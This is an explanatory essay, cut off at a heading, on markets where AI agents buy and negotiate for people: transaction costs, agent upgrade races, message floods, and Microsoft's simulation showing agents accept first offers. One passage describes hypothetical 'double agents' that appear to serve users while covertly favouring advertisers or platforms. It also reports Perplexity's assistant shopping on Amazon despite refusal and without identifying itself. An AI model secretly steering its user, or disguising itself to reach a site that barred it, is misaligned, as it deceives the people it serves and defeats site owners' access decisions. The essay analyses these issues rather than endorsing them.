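# Markets of AI agents: how they work, who can exploit whom, and what could prevent it

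## What a market of AI agents is

In a market of AI agents, software does some or all of the buying and selling for people and firms. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions towards a goal someone else has set, such as searching, writing messages, filling in forms, making offers and paying. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues on the economics of these agents, uses "principal" for both a shopper who sends out an assistant and a shop that uses an agent to deal with its customers. When both buyers and sellers are represented by agents that deal with each other directly, the market is called a two-sided agent market.

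Online shops have long used software to help customers choose, but a conventional recommendation system has fixed inputs and outputs. Netflix's system, an example from Shahidi and colleagues, cannot suggest a financial product, even if a viewer's habits give some clue about which one would suit them. An AI agent takes any request its principal can put into words and acts on it.

### One purchase, from request to payment

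Suppose a woman tells her agent to find a used desk chair with adjustable arms, delivered this week, for no more than $80. The agent turns the request into searches, reads listings on several sites and drops the ones that fail her conditions. It asks sellers about details missing from their listings, such as whether the arms adjust or the fabric is torn. Offers come back at different times and on different terms. The agent compares them, makes a counter-offer and, once a seller agrees, pays and arranges delivery.

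Much can go wrong between a principal and her agent before any seller gets involved. She may not mention that she can't stand the smell of cigarette smoke, because it doesn't occur to her. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish this failure, where the principal doesn't fully state what she wants, from one where the agent misreads what she did state. They add that a good agent also has to recognise when to stop and ask.

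Products on sale in late 2026 cover most of this sequence. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the United States in September. According to PYMNTS's *Meta Targets Mass Market Automation With New Muse AI Agent*, Muse can open a browser, fill out forms, negotiate for the user and keep working after the user closes the app. It also acts on details the user mentioned only once, such as a friend's dietary restrictions, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026).

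Payment runs through Link, a digital wallet from the payment company Stripe. The user approves the total for every purchase in the chat. More than a million businesses accept Link, and Stripe explains that Muse checks out there with the user's saved payment method. Elsewhere, Link issues a virtual card that works once, for the approved purchase only. Muse never sees the underlying payment details. Approving every purchase may soon become optional. In *Giving agents the ability to pay*, Stripe describes plans to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent may buy without asking. OpenAI's "Wallet", released in November 2026, already lets agents pay within limits the customer sets.

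### Three arrangements

The chair purchase could take place in three quite different settings, and much of what can go wrong depends on which one it is.

In the simplest arrangement, only one side has an agent. The buyer's agent visits an ordinary online store and uses it as a person would, browsing, filling the basket and typing in the address. If the store posts fixed prices, the agent can't haggle, so it helps by finding the right item at the right store. The seller can instead be the one with the agent, as when a shop's AI service agent answers a human customer.

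In the second setting, the agent belongs to the platform that hosts the sale. Shahidi and colleagues call this a "bowling-shoe" agent because the customer uses the house's equipment. They contrast it with a "bring-your-own" agent, which carries the user's instructions from site to site. The platform's agent is easy to start using and has access to data that outsiders lack, but it is hard to take elsewhere and may steer the customer towards whatever suits the platform. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) describes how Walmart's Sparky agent takes over the basket when a shopper picks a Walmart item inside Google's Gemini. Amazon is building its own agents and blocks outside ones.

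The third setting is the open two-sided market, where the buyer's agent deals with the seller's agent without a retailer in between. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives an example with three agents. Two travellers each send an agent to book the same accommodation for the same date, and a third agent handles the booking. One traveller cares most about the beach and the other about public transport. Their agents can bid against each other, or one can give way in return for a payment from the other in a currency made for agents. It can then spend that currency on a later request that matters more to its user.

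In such a market, each side's agent has information about what its principal would accept and a reason to conceal it, so the price depends on how well each agent bargains. Shahidi and colleagues warn that dealings between agents are also harder for a consumer to inspect than a web page. For now, evidence of agents bargaining on both sides is easier to find in experiments, such as Anthropic's Project Deal, than in sales figures.

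### Who gains from a deal

To compare these settings we need a measure of how well each party does. Economists start from the reservation price: the most a buyer would pay, or the least a seller would accept. Say the buyer would pay up to $80 for the chair and the seller would take $30. The surplus, meaning the total gain from the trade, is the difference:

surplus = $80 − $30 = $50

The price divides this $50 between the buyer and the seller. At a price *p*, the buyer gains 80 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 30. At $55, each gains $25. At $70, the buyer gains $10 and the seller gains $40. Bargaining over the price moves money from one side to the other without changing the total, so a skilled negotiator benefits its principal but not society as a whole.

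Other failures shrink the total. If the two agents misunderstand each other and make no deal, the whole $50 is lost. If the buyer's agent pays $60 for a chair that turns out to be worth only $45 to her, she loses $15 and the seller still gains $30, so the trade produces $15 when it could have produced $50.

Consumer welfare is the value buyers receive minus the price they pay, summed over all buyers. It counts the value they actually receive, so purchases they regret lower it. A market can have many trades and create a large surplus but still leave consumer welfare low if sellers capture most of the gains.

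### Why economists expect these markets to grow

The argument goes back to Ronald Coase, who wrote in 1937 about the costs of using a market. Someone has to learn the prices, negotiate the terms, write the contract and check that the other side keeps to it. The costs of doing this, called transaction costs, can prevent a trade that would otherwise benefit both parties. If an evening of searching and haggling costs the chair's buyer $35 of her time, and answering messages costs the seller $20, the two of them spend $55 to obtain a surplus of $50, so the trade is not worth making. If agents can do the same work for $1 a side, the trade goes ahead and the buyer and seller keep $48 of the surplus.

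Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents could do most of the activities on Coase's list at very low cost per task. Some of the resulting demand will replace work that people already do themselves or pay human brokers to do. The rest will come from tasks nobody would have bothered with before, such as collecting a dozen quotes for a small repair. Companies may also start to buy components that they now make in-house because finding and supervising a supplier is too much trouble.

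An agent can be worth using even if its decisions are slightly worse than the user's own, as long as using it takes almost no effort. Agents should also change the pace of bargaining. Standard models assume that negotiators are impatient, because human time is scarce. An agent is limited mainly by computing power, so it can run many negotiations at once and start them very early. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in the summer of 2027.

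Easier search should also increase competition among sellers. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) think that agents acting as personal shoppers would push markets towards the frictionless textbook economy, in which no one can do better without someone else doing worse. But they see a gap between what people want and what their agents choose, which can leave shoppers with the wrong goods. If many agents err in the same direction, such as by favouring certain marketplaces, their errors don't cancel out as independent, random errors would in a large market, and prices stop reflecting what people want. Hadfield and Koh also cite a model in which agents' distorted choices lower market prices enough to leave consumers better off despite the mistakes.

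The internet mostly did not eliminate price differences between sellers, although many economists expected it to because it made searching easier. Similar predictions about agents therefore call for caution. One explanation is that comparing prices still took human time, which becomes more valuable as people become more productive. Agents would remove the need for that time, but sellers could respond by making their prices harder to compare. Making it easier to act also causes crowding. When anyone can send a tailored job application with no effort, employers receive too many and find it harder to pick the right candidate.

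It also matters how fully a person can put their wishes into an instruction. Someone selling a house mostly cares about price and speed, but a buyer cares about the commute, the schools, the light, the neighbours and much else, and small errors on each point add up. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which "AI clones" search for a partner on a person's behalf. When enough dimensions matter in the model, the person does better by meeting two candidates than by sending an imperfect clone to search infinitely many.

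This is in tension with another prediction in *The Coasean Singularity*, that agents will catch on first where people already hire human agents, such as in housing and job search. Those markets favour agents because the stakes are high and there is a lot of searching, but preferences in them are hard to write down. The transaction-cost argument gives good reason to expect many more trades through agents. It is much less useful for predicting which markets will come first, and it doesn't establish who will keep the gains.

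### Designed or unplanned, sealed or open

Tomašev and colleagues classify agent markets by how they originated and how separate they are from the human economy. Someone may design a market on purpose, or it may emerge because many people started using agents. They call a market "permeable" if money and shocks pass easily between it and the human economy, and "impermeable" if they don't.

A market of agents can be designed or unplanned, and sealed or open, in any combination. A laboratory test in which agents trade with play money is designed and sealed. Agents that buy from ordinary stores with their users' dollars form an unplanned, open market, which the paper treats as equivalent to agents joining the existing economy. A market with a special agent currency, exchangeable for ordinary money only under supervision, would fall between these two. A perfectly sealed market would be useless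 because nothing of value could leave it.

The reason to seal off a market of AI agents from the rest of the economy is to stop a crash from spreading. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices, at a speed no human could match. Tomašev and colleagues worry that a crash among agents could spill over in the same way. They add that no single firm is likely to prevent this alone, because how open the market is depends on everyone's choices together. In 2025 they predicted that a vast, open agent economy would arise by accident unless people deliberately changed course.

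The autumn of 2026 fits that forecast rather well. To check out at an online store, an agent can use a commerce protocol, which is a channel built for agents through which the store hands over its checkout, or it can operate the pages made for humans. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) tracks both methods across the merchants that use Forter's fraud-prevention service. The share of agents' orders placed through store pages rose from 15% in the week of September 7 to 80% in the week of November 23. Muse, which works through store pages, appeared between those weeks and accounted for 53% of the orders in the later week.

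### How far use has come

Figures on AI shopping differ by a factor of hundreds, mostly because they measure different things. Forter distinguishes between orders that an agent placed itself, visits by shoppers who clicked through from an AI assistant, and the much broader category of sales in which AI played any part.

By that broad measure, AI is already a normal part of shopping. The software company Salesforce forecast that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of the $357 billion in worldwide online sales in the week ending November 30, 2026, or about a fifth, according to 财联社's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元* (2026), a Chinese newswire report. The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) puts the share of shoppers who start that week's shopping with AI at one in five. In a National Retail Federation survey cited in NPR's *What to know before using AI agents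 for Black Friday shopping* (2026), 59% of consumers planned to use AI in some way over the Black Friday weekend.

People who start shopping with AI rarely use it to complete the purchase. About 61 million Americans begin their shopping research with AI, PYMNTS reports, but 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases were made on Amazon's own website, where outside agents can't buy.

AI agents complete a tiny fraction of all purchases. Landymore (2026), citing the New York Times in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, reports that Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe processed over the same weekend a year earlier. The comparison is rough because the years differ and agents can pay by other means.

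虎嗅网's *美国黑五消费* (2026), a Chinese commentary, gives a higher share, 0.4% of online transactions and 0.2% of their value, and credits Forter. These two numbers are hard to reconcile with Forter's order sizes. The average agent order was $218 this season, against $98 for direct purchases, so 0.4% of transactions should make up nearly 0.9% of the value. One of these figures seems to be wrong, but all of the shares are below 1%.

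Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders in the holiday week as in the 2025 peak season. It gives no absolute number, and a multiple that large mostly reflects a starting point close to zero. Over the three months to November 29, 72% of agent orders were for $200 or less. These purchases look little like the high-stakes markets where Shahidi and colleagues expected agents to gain ground first, but Forter tracks online merchants and would not detect an agent working on a house sale or a job search.

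Agents' limited competence and shoppers' lack of trust seem to hold back completed purchases. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that Visa, the card company, had 22 personal agents each make 15 shopping trips for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work with a games console. While 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, only 23% would trust it to handle a transaction. Muse's traffic also leans towards research, with 84% of its requests going to product and search pages, according to data from the security company HUMAN cited in *Agentic AI* (Mousicos, 2026). But a high share is to be expected even when shoppers do buy, since any shopper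 looks at many pages before paying once.

It is harder to tell how widely companies use agents for procurement. Shahidi and colleagues name it among the markets where agents should catch on early, because comparing suppliers takes so much effort and human consultants already earn a living from it. Stripe offers businesses tools to build their own wallets and cards for agents. But the holiday figures cover shoppers, and the availability of payment tools doesn't show how many purchasing departments let an agent choose a supplier, let alone negotiate the contract.

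## What users, sellers and agent providers are rewarded for

When a firm lets an agent negotiate its contracts, how well its choice of agent works depends on which agent the other side chose. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, model this choice as a game played before any bargaining starts. Each player picks an agent, meaning a model together with its instructions and tools. A player's payoff is what it expects to gain when the agents deal with each other, minus the cost of its own agent. The predicted outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices at which no player could do better by changing only its own. This outcome can still leave every player worse off than some other set of choices would.

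### An upgrade race

Suppose two traders, A and B, split $100 equally when their agents are equally good. Either can upgrade to a better agent for $4. If only one upgrades, that trader gets $10 of the other's share. If both upgrade, they are evenly matched again.

| | B keeps the basic agent | B upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the basic agent** | A $50, B $50 | A $40, B $56 |
| **A upgrades** | A $56, B $40 | A $46, B $46 |

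Upgrading raises A's payoff from $50 to $56 if B keeps the basic agent, and from $40 to $46 if B upgrades. B faces the same payoffs, so both upgrade, and each ends up $4 poorer than if neither had. The $8 they lose between them goes to the companies that provide the agents. The traders could promise each other not to upgrade, but each would gain by breaking the promise, and each would find it hard to tell from the other side's messages which model it was using.

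The traders avoid this trap if an upgrade costs more than $10, because then neither would buy one. Upgrading can also be worthwhile for both if better agents create value, for instance by discovering that the buyer doesn't mind waiting a week for delivery, which saves the seller money. Suppose each upgrade adds *v* dollars to the total, and the traders share this equally. When both upgrade, each gets 50 + *v* − 4, so both gain if *v* is more than $4. For example, each ends up with $52 if *v* is $6, but the trap remains if *v* is $2, because each then gets only $48.

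Madmon and Tennenholtz's example shows that players can also spend too little on their agents. Two parties bargain over a contract, and each chooses between a strong model and a cheap one. The second party can also add a tool that looks up market prices, which makes the bargaining more efficient but shifts power towards whoever has the tool. Strong models increase the total gain, but each party pays for its own model and shares the benefit. Both choose the cheap model, the second party adds the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. With strong models and no tool, they would have received 3.91 and 4.23. Banning the tool would raise the combined payoff from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second party would get only 3.85, slightly less than before, and so has a reason to oppose the ban.

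Two agents can also be incompatible. In another of the paper's examples, one firm prefers its agent to negotiate in ordinary language, while the other prefers a rigid format that is cheaper to process. If both use the same format, their combined payoff is 8, but a mismatch gives each a payoff of −2. In one equilibrium, each firm chooses at random but is more likely to pick the format it prefers. They then mismatch about half the time, and their expected combined payoff falls below 2.

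The payoffs in these examples are invented. For a more realistic test, Madmon and Tennenholtz used results from GLEE, a benchmark in which language models bargain by making alternating offers under dozens of different market conditions. Each of two players could pick any of 13 models, and the only equilibrium paired Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They calculated that a platform that recommended pairs of models and rewarded both players for accepting could raise the combined payoff by about 30%. The payoffs exclude what the models cost, so the loss comes from how the agents bargained, not from spending on upgrades. The results come from real bargaining between models that are now old, but Madmon and Tennenholtz calculated which models rational players would pick rather than observing firms choose them.

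The cost of an upgrade race depends on what sets the price of a good agent. The best human negotiators charge more because they are scarce. Shahidi and colleagues point out that software can be copied for almost nothing, which should keep agents cheap. But if an agent bargains better when it uses more computing power, its price could rise with the stakes of the deal. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, worry that such a race would favour whoever already has more computing power, data and skill. A trader who can't afford the $4 upgrade is left with $40. Stocker and Lehr also think agents could replace common market prices with prices negotiated buyer by buyer. The race would then spread to purchases that involve no bargaining today.

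### Messages that cost almost nothing to send

Cheap messages create a similar trap with many more players. Suppose an enquiry costs a buyer's agent one cent and has a 1% chance of finding a chair worth $5 more to the buyer. The expected benefit is five cents, so the agent should send it. If answering takes 20 cents' worth of the seller's time, the enquiry does 16 cents more harm than good, but the buyer's agent has no reason to consider the seller's cost. Every other buyer's agent faces the same calculation.

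When agents write job applications, employers also lose a sign of how interested the applicant is. A carefully tailored letter used to show that the applicant cared enough to spend an evening on it, but an agent can write one in seconds. Shahidi and colleagues expect the same to happen to direct messages and offers to buy.

Some agents do send far too many messages, at least in simulation. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents to order food or home improvements. When the maximum number of search results an agent received was raised from 3 to 100, customers using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash went from sending about 5 messages each to more than 110 on average, and their welfare fell. GPT-5 levelled off at around 40 messages per customer, and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed between 10 and 15 however many results it received. The low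 cost of sending messages therefore isn't enough to produce a flood. The volume also depends on how persistent the model is, and newer models may behave differently.

The businesses in that simulation were agents too, so no human had to answer the messages. If real sellers also use agents, enquiries will no longer be much of a burden, but interview slots, house viewings and Saturday-night restaurant tables will still be limited. An agent that books four tables while its user decides between them keeps three from other diners.

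Shahidi and colleagues suggest that platforms may respond to this burden by charging people for each post. Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, already offers a version of this for web traffic. Its "pay-per-crawl" feature, introduced in 2025, lets site owners charge automated visitors.

### Listings written for agents

Sellers whose customers use agents want the agents to pick their listings, which could be good for buyers. For example, many people are on phone contracts that don't suit how they use their phones, and phone companies profit from the mismatch. An agent that compared each contract with its user's actual calls would end that income. Shahidi and colleagues expect rational agents to be hard to sway with advertising or cleverly arranged menus. Demand would then move towards better products, and sellers would have more reason to make them.

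But sellers can also study what agents respond to and supply that instead. Someone selling the desk chair could fill the listing with every phrase a buyer might use, such as "back pain", "small flat" and "adjustable", without improving the chair. Shahidi and colleagues note that optimising content for language models is already a young field. Sellers may also gain more from replying quickly than from offering better quality. Most of the agents in Microsoft's simulation accepted the first proposal they received, and Microsoft warns that this would push businesses to compete on speed.

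Prices give sellers more room to do this. Suppose one shop lists the chair at $58, then adds $14 for delivery and $9 for the arms, while another charges $75 for everything. An agent that sorts by listed price picks the first shop and pays $81. A more careful agent adds up the charges, so the shop has to try harder, perhaps by revealing the delivery fee only at the last step or selling the chair in a bundle that no other shop offers.

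Even without such tricks, better search can raise prices when products differ from one another, according to research cited by Shahidi and colleagues. A buyer whose agent finds exactly the right chair is less interested in a cheaper one that is nearly right, so the seller can charge more. If the agent also tells the seller how well the chair suits her, the seller can set a price just for her. She may therefore be better off if her agent withholds some of her preferences.

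Whether agents end up rewarding quality probably depends on how easily sellers can fake the evidence the agents use. A seller can add an adjective to a listing for free, but can't so easily fake a return rate that the platform measures itself. All of this is still prediction, except that the optimisation business already exists. A later section covers outright false listings.

### Agents with divided loyalties

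Few users build their own agents, so the companies that build them have a chance to serve someone else as well. Stocker and Lehr, drawing on work by Whitt and by Schneier, describe "double agents" that supposedly work for the user while subtly favouring other parties, which they call "shadow principals". These could be the agent's developer, the platform it runs on or an advertiser.

How a provider earns money can create such a conflict. Human agents often charge a percentage of the sale. An AI agent on a 5% commission would earn $4 from an $80 chair but $2.50 from a $50 one, although its user would rather pay $50. Shahidi and colleagues think that agents may instead become free services funded by advertising, as search engines are, or come bundled with a phone or a delivery service. Advertisers now pay websites for human attention. If agents do the browsing, that attention is worth less,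 and Stocker and Lehr suggest that companies may redirect their advertising budgets to developing the agents.

The user would have trouble noticing the influence, because she sees the chair her agent recommends but not the ones it passed over, and a poor recommendation could just as well be a mistake. The influence could also enter through data that outside companies feed to the agent, without any instruction to favour a particular shop. Technically skilled users can customise an agent to guard against some of this influence, but most people will use one without customising it. Stocker and Lehr add that the better an agent serves its user, the more she trusts it, and the more harm it can do if it later acts against her interests.

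Competition should limit the problem. Shahidi and colleagues expect strong demand for reliable information about how agents perform, and a provider caught taking money to steer its users could lose those users. But providers may tune their agents to do well on published tests, and an agent that has spent two years learning a user's tastes is hard to replace. The argument about double agents is still theoretical. It rests on the economics of delegation and on experience with search engines and social media, which have similar conflicts of interest.

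### The fight over access

A user's own agent can compare prices elsewhere and skip advertisements, which gives a platform a commercial reason to block it. Platforms also have security reasons, and the two are hard to separate in practice.

Amazon has gone furthest in blocking outside agents. According to PPC Land, in August 2025 it barred bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in its robots.txt file, which lists the bots a website allows. Meanwhile, Amazon had launched a shopping chatbot, Rufus, and was testing "Buy For Me", a feature that buys from other companies' websites while the shopper stays in Amazon's app.

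Amazon's main legal dispute over AI agents is with Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that the company's AI products could not use its store, and repeated this after the launch, but Comet's assistant shopped there anyway. The assistant also didn't send the line of text that identifies an AI agent to a website, which would have let Amazon block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

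Amazon argues that anyone who offers to buy from other businesses on customers' behalf should do so openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, and compares this to how food delivery apps deal with restaurants. According to Customer Experience Dive, Amazon also claimed that Comet may endanger customers' data and doesn't let them shop for the best prices. Perplexity replied that Amazon cares more about showing people advertisements and sponsored results than about making shopping easier, as Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported. Both could be right, since blocking agents protects Amazon's customers from badly secured ones but also protects its advertising income when an agent works well.

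Amazon won at first. On March 9, 2026, a district judge issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is under way. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required the company to destroy the Amazon data the agents had collected, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). The appeals court suspended the order during the appeal and then cancelled it on August 4.

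The appeal depended on how the assistant works. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon, as any browser does. The assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Smith (2026) therefore concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool, and that Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. He also warned that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

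The ruling leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for its assistant's actions, and Amazon can still regulate access through the terms its customers agree to. Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left the ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

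Amazon then turned to its terms of use. On September 20 it began to block Meta's agent Muse, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the block as part of a larger fight over who controls the customer relationship. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) points out that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. As of late September 2026, Perplexity was under no injunction, the lawsuit was continuing, and no court had ruled on whether Amazon's terms can keep agents out.

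### How good are the platforms' reasons?

Amazon's security concerns are reasonable in principle, because an agent that shops from a customer's account can access the customer's address, order history and saved cards. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse uses passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

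Judge Smith, however, called Amazon's argument about security risks weak. Only one of the risks described by Amazon's expert involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. Perplexity said that the expert couldn't fully reproduce the risks and that the company had dealt with them anyway. The judge's assessment covers one browser and one set of documents, so it doesn't show that agents in general are safe to let in.

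Outside agents also cost platforms money. Websites have to pay for the extra traffic, and Amazon's employees spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet. The effect on liability is less clear. If an agent orders the wrong chair, the shop may have to handle the return and the angry customer, although it didn't cause the mistake. But Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works at Amazon, count lower liability among the advantages for a platform that lets customers bring their own agents, since it doesn't have to answer for an agent it didn't supply.

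Blocking can also make the security problem worse. If a store turns away every agent that identifies itself, an agent can shop there only by passing for a human. The store then has more trouble telling a customer's assistant from a fraudster's bot, which strengthens its case for blocking. Admitting only agents that identify themselves would remove much of the reason to disguise them. Amazon may adopt a similar policy. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2025 that the company was talking to possible partners about outside agents, according to PPC Land.

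### Open and closed markets

Other retailers have made different choices. PYMNTS reports that QVC, a home-shopping retailer, lets agents complete purchases. Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents away from its own checkout. In Walmart's arrangement with Google's Gemini, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket, so Walmart can reach Google's users without giving up the customer relationship to Google.

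A store's size may explain part of the difference. Shoppers who can't use their agent on Amazon may well go there anyway, since most recent AI-assisted purchases in the United States ended on Amazon's site. A smaller shop that blocks agents is more likely to lose the sale to a shop that allows them. This is only a guess from a handful of companies, but it suggests that the stores with the most to gain from steering their customers are also the least likely to lose sales by blocking other agents.

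*The Agentic Economy* (2025), by Rothschild and co-authors, considers where such choices could lead, and Shahidi and colleagues cite it for the possibility that platforms will stop serving users directly and require them to go through an agent the platform prefers. Microsoft, whose researchers wrote the paper, contrasts these closed "walled gardens" with open two-sided markets and says that each has trade-offs in security, convenience and competition. A closed platform can check every agent it admits and remove the ones that misbehave, but its customers can't easily send an agent to compare its offers with a rival's. Customers can make that comparison in an open market, but someone other than a platform owner has to keep out frauds.

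## How agents choose among offers, and why the first offer often wins

An open market benefits a customer only if her agent compares the offers it receives. Microsoft's simulated market, Magentic Marketplace, is one of the few tests of whether agents do this when sellers also have agents.

### How the simulation works

The agents in Magentic Marketplace communicate through a central server and can take five actions: search, send a text message, send an order proposal, pay, and fetch new messages. An order proposal lists items, quantities and prices, and a customer's agent accepts one by paying for it. Only customers' agents can search and pay, and only businesses' agents can make proposals. A customer's agent therefore has to start every conversation and then decide when to stop gathering information.

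Microsoft invented all the customers and businesses, so it could control what each one wanted or sold. Besides the market of 100 customers and 300 businesses, it ran a smaller one with 33 customers and 99 businesses. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in the other. Each customer wanted one to three items plus one or two extras, such as outdoor seating or a background-checked crew. Alice Babel, for example, wanted crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Several restaurants sold what each customer wanted, at different prices, but only some had the right extras. The search results gave just names and descriptions, so an agent had to ask about the rest.

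Microsoft scored each purchase with a simple formula:

U = V × F − P

*U* is the customer's utility, her gain from the purchase in dollars. *V* is the value to her of getting everything she asked for. *F*, for fit, is 1 if the purchase includes every item and extra she wanted, and 0 otherwise. *P* is the price she pays. Consumer welfare is the sum of *U* over all completed purchases.

Microsoft set *V* at twice the average price of the requested items. If a plate of flautas costs $11 on average, Alice's *V* is $22. She gains $11 if she pays the average price at a suitable restaurant, and $13 if she pays $9. If she pays $11 at a restaurant without live music, *F* is 0 and she loses $11, the same as if she had received no food. Most people would mind missing the music less than missing the meal, so the formula probably exaggerates the harm when a restaurant meets most of a request but not all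 of it. Microsoft calls the set-up a starting point and encourages others to develop better measures.

### How well customers did

Microsoft built agents on six proprietary models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and three that anyone can download (GPT-OSS-20b, Qwen3-4b and Qwen3-14b). Each customer's agent had the items' average prices and instructions to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price.

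Microsoft used two kinds of search to separate finding businesses from dealing with them. With "perfect" search, the agent started with the three businesses that best matched the request. With ordinary search, it wrote its own query and read the results ten at a time. Microsoft compared both with simple rules for choosing a business, and with the best possible outcome, in which every customer buys from the cheapest suitable business.

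With ordinary search, the proprietary models served their customers better than choosing at random among businesses that sold the right items, or choosing the cheapest of those businesses without checking the extras. They did worse than choosing at random among fully suitable businesses. With perfect search, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash beat that last method too and came close to the best possible outcome, according to Microsoft's paper. Microsoft's online summary also lists GPT-4.1 as close to the best possible outcome, but alongside GPT-5 and the two Claude models instead of Gemini.

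The agents' main difficulty was therefore finding suitable businesses. Once they had three good candidates, the better models could ask the right questions and complete the purchase. Qwen3-14b couldn't do even that reliably. It sometimes stopped before paying, made purchases with no apparent criteria, or described an action as wrong while carrying it out.

### Longer lists, worse purchases

More search results should help a customer, or at least do no harm, since an agent can always ignore the extra ones. Yet in Microsoft's test of longer lists, which used ordinary search, welfare fell with every model. These are the approximate welfare totals for the larger restaurant market, where the best possible outcome was about 2,200:

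| Model | Up to 3 results | Up to 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |

Microsoft reports that welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The text of the online summary gives GPT-5's final total as 1,400, but its chart shows 1,100, which is consistent with a 44% fall from 2,000. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, a setting that makes it think less before it acts, so its results may understate what it could do.

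The models went wrong in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4 sent few enquiries, and many of them went to businesses that didn't offer what the customer wanted. Gemini 2.5 Flash sent a very large number of messages and reached nearly every business on the list, but its customers still ended up worse off.

Microsoft suggests one explanation for both. When an agent writes to many unsuitable businesses, their replies fill up its context window, the text a model can consider at once. Unsuitable businesses are also more likely to be among the first to make an offer, so an agent that tends to accept early offers will buy badly. This is a hypothesis, and Microsoft thinks the effect could come as much from its own design choices as from anything inherent in markets of agents.

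### Does the first offer really win?

Microsoft first tested whether the order of search results affects what agents choose, using three businesses that were identical except for their place in the list. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each business about equally often. Qwen3-4b, a small model, chose the business listed last in 57% of restaurant searches and 67% of contractor searches.

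Microsoft then looked at the order in which *offers* arrived, and this time the same proprietary models were biased. In the results charted in Microsoft's summary, GPT-4o and Qwen3-4b accepted the first offer every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 93% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 87% and GPT-OSS-20b 80%. Across all the tests, Microsoft gives a range of 60% to 100% and describes the advantage of being first as 10- to 30-fold. The mildest case was well below 10-fold: when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a 4.5-fold advantage.

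These ratios are imprecise. All the reported shares are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 15 purchases. If so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 14 first offers and one third offer, and switching just one of those purchases from the first offer to the third would have cut its ratio from 14 to 6.5. The preference for first offers is still hard to explain by chance. An agent choosing at random among three offers would have less than a 1 in 3,000 chance of accepting the first at least 12 times out of 15, and only about a 3% chance of accepting it at least nine times, which was GPT-4.1's lowest result.

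The preference hurts customers only if later offers are better. Microsoft says the businesses in the search test were identical, but it doesn't say whether the offers in this test were, and it didn't measure whether buyers lost anything. If the offers were the same, the customer lost nothing by taking the first and saved some time. The test would then show that agents choose the fastest of several equal sellers, but not whether they pass up better deals.

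The welfare results give some reason to doubt that agents always take the first suitable offer. If suitable offers arrived in no particular order, an agent that took the first one would do about as well as one that chose at random among suitable businesses. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than that with perfect search, so they probably compared some prices, unless the search had already favoured cheap businesses.

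But an agent that pays before the other offers arrive usually can't know whether they will be better. Microsoft reports that the agents with a 100% rate never waited to compare. It calls this "satisficing", an idea that goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. In a 1955 passage that Papi quotes, Simon observed that people often examine options one at a time and take the first satisfactory one. This could explain why the same models treated search results fairly and offers unfairly. Search results arrive together, so an agent can compare them without waiting, but an agent that already has an acceptable offer must decide to wait for another.

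### What waiting is worth

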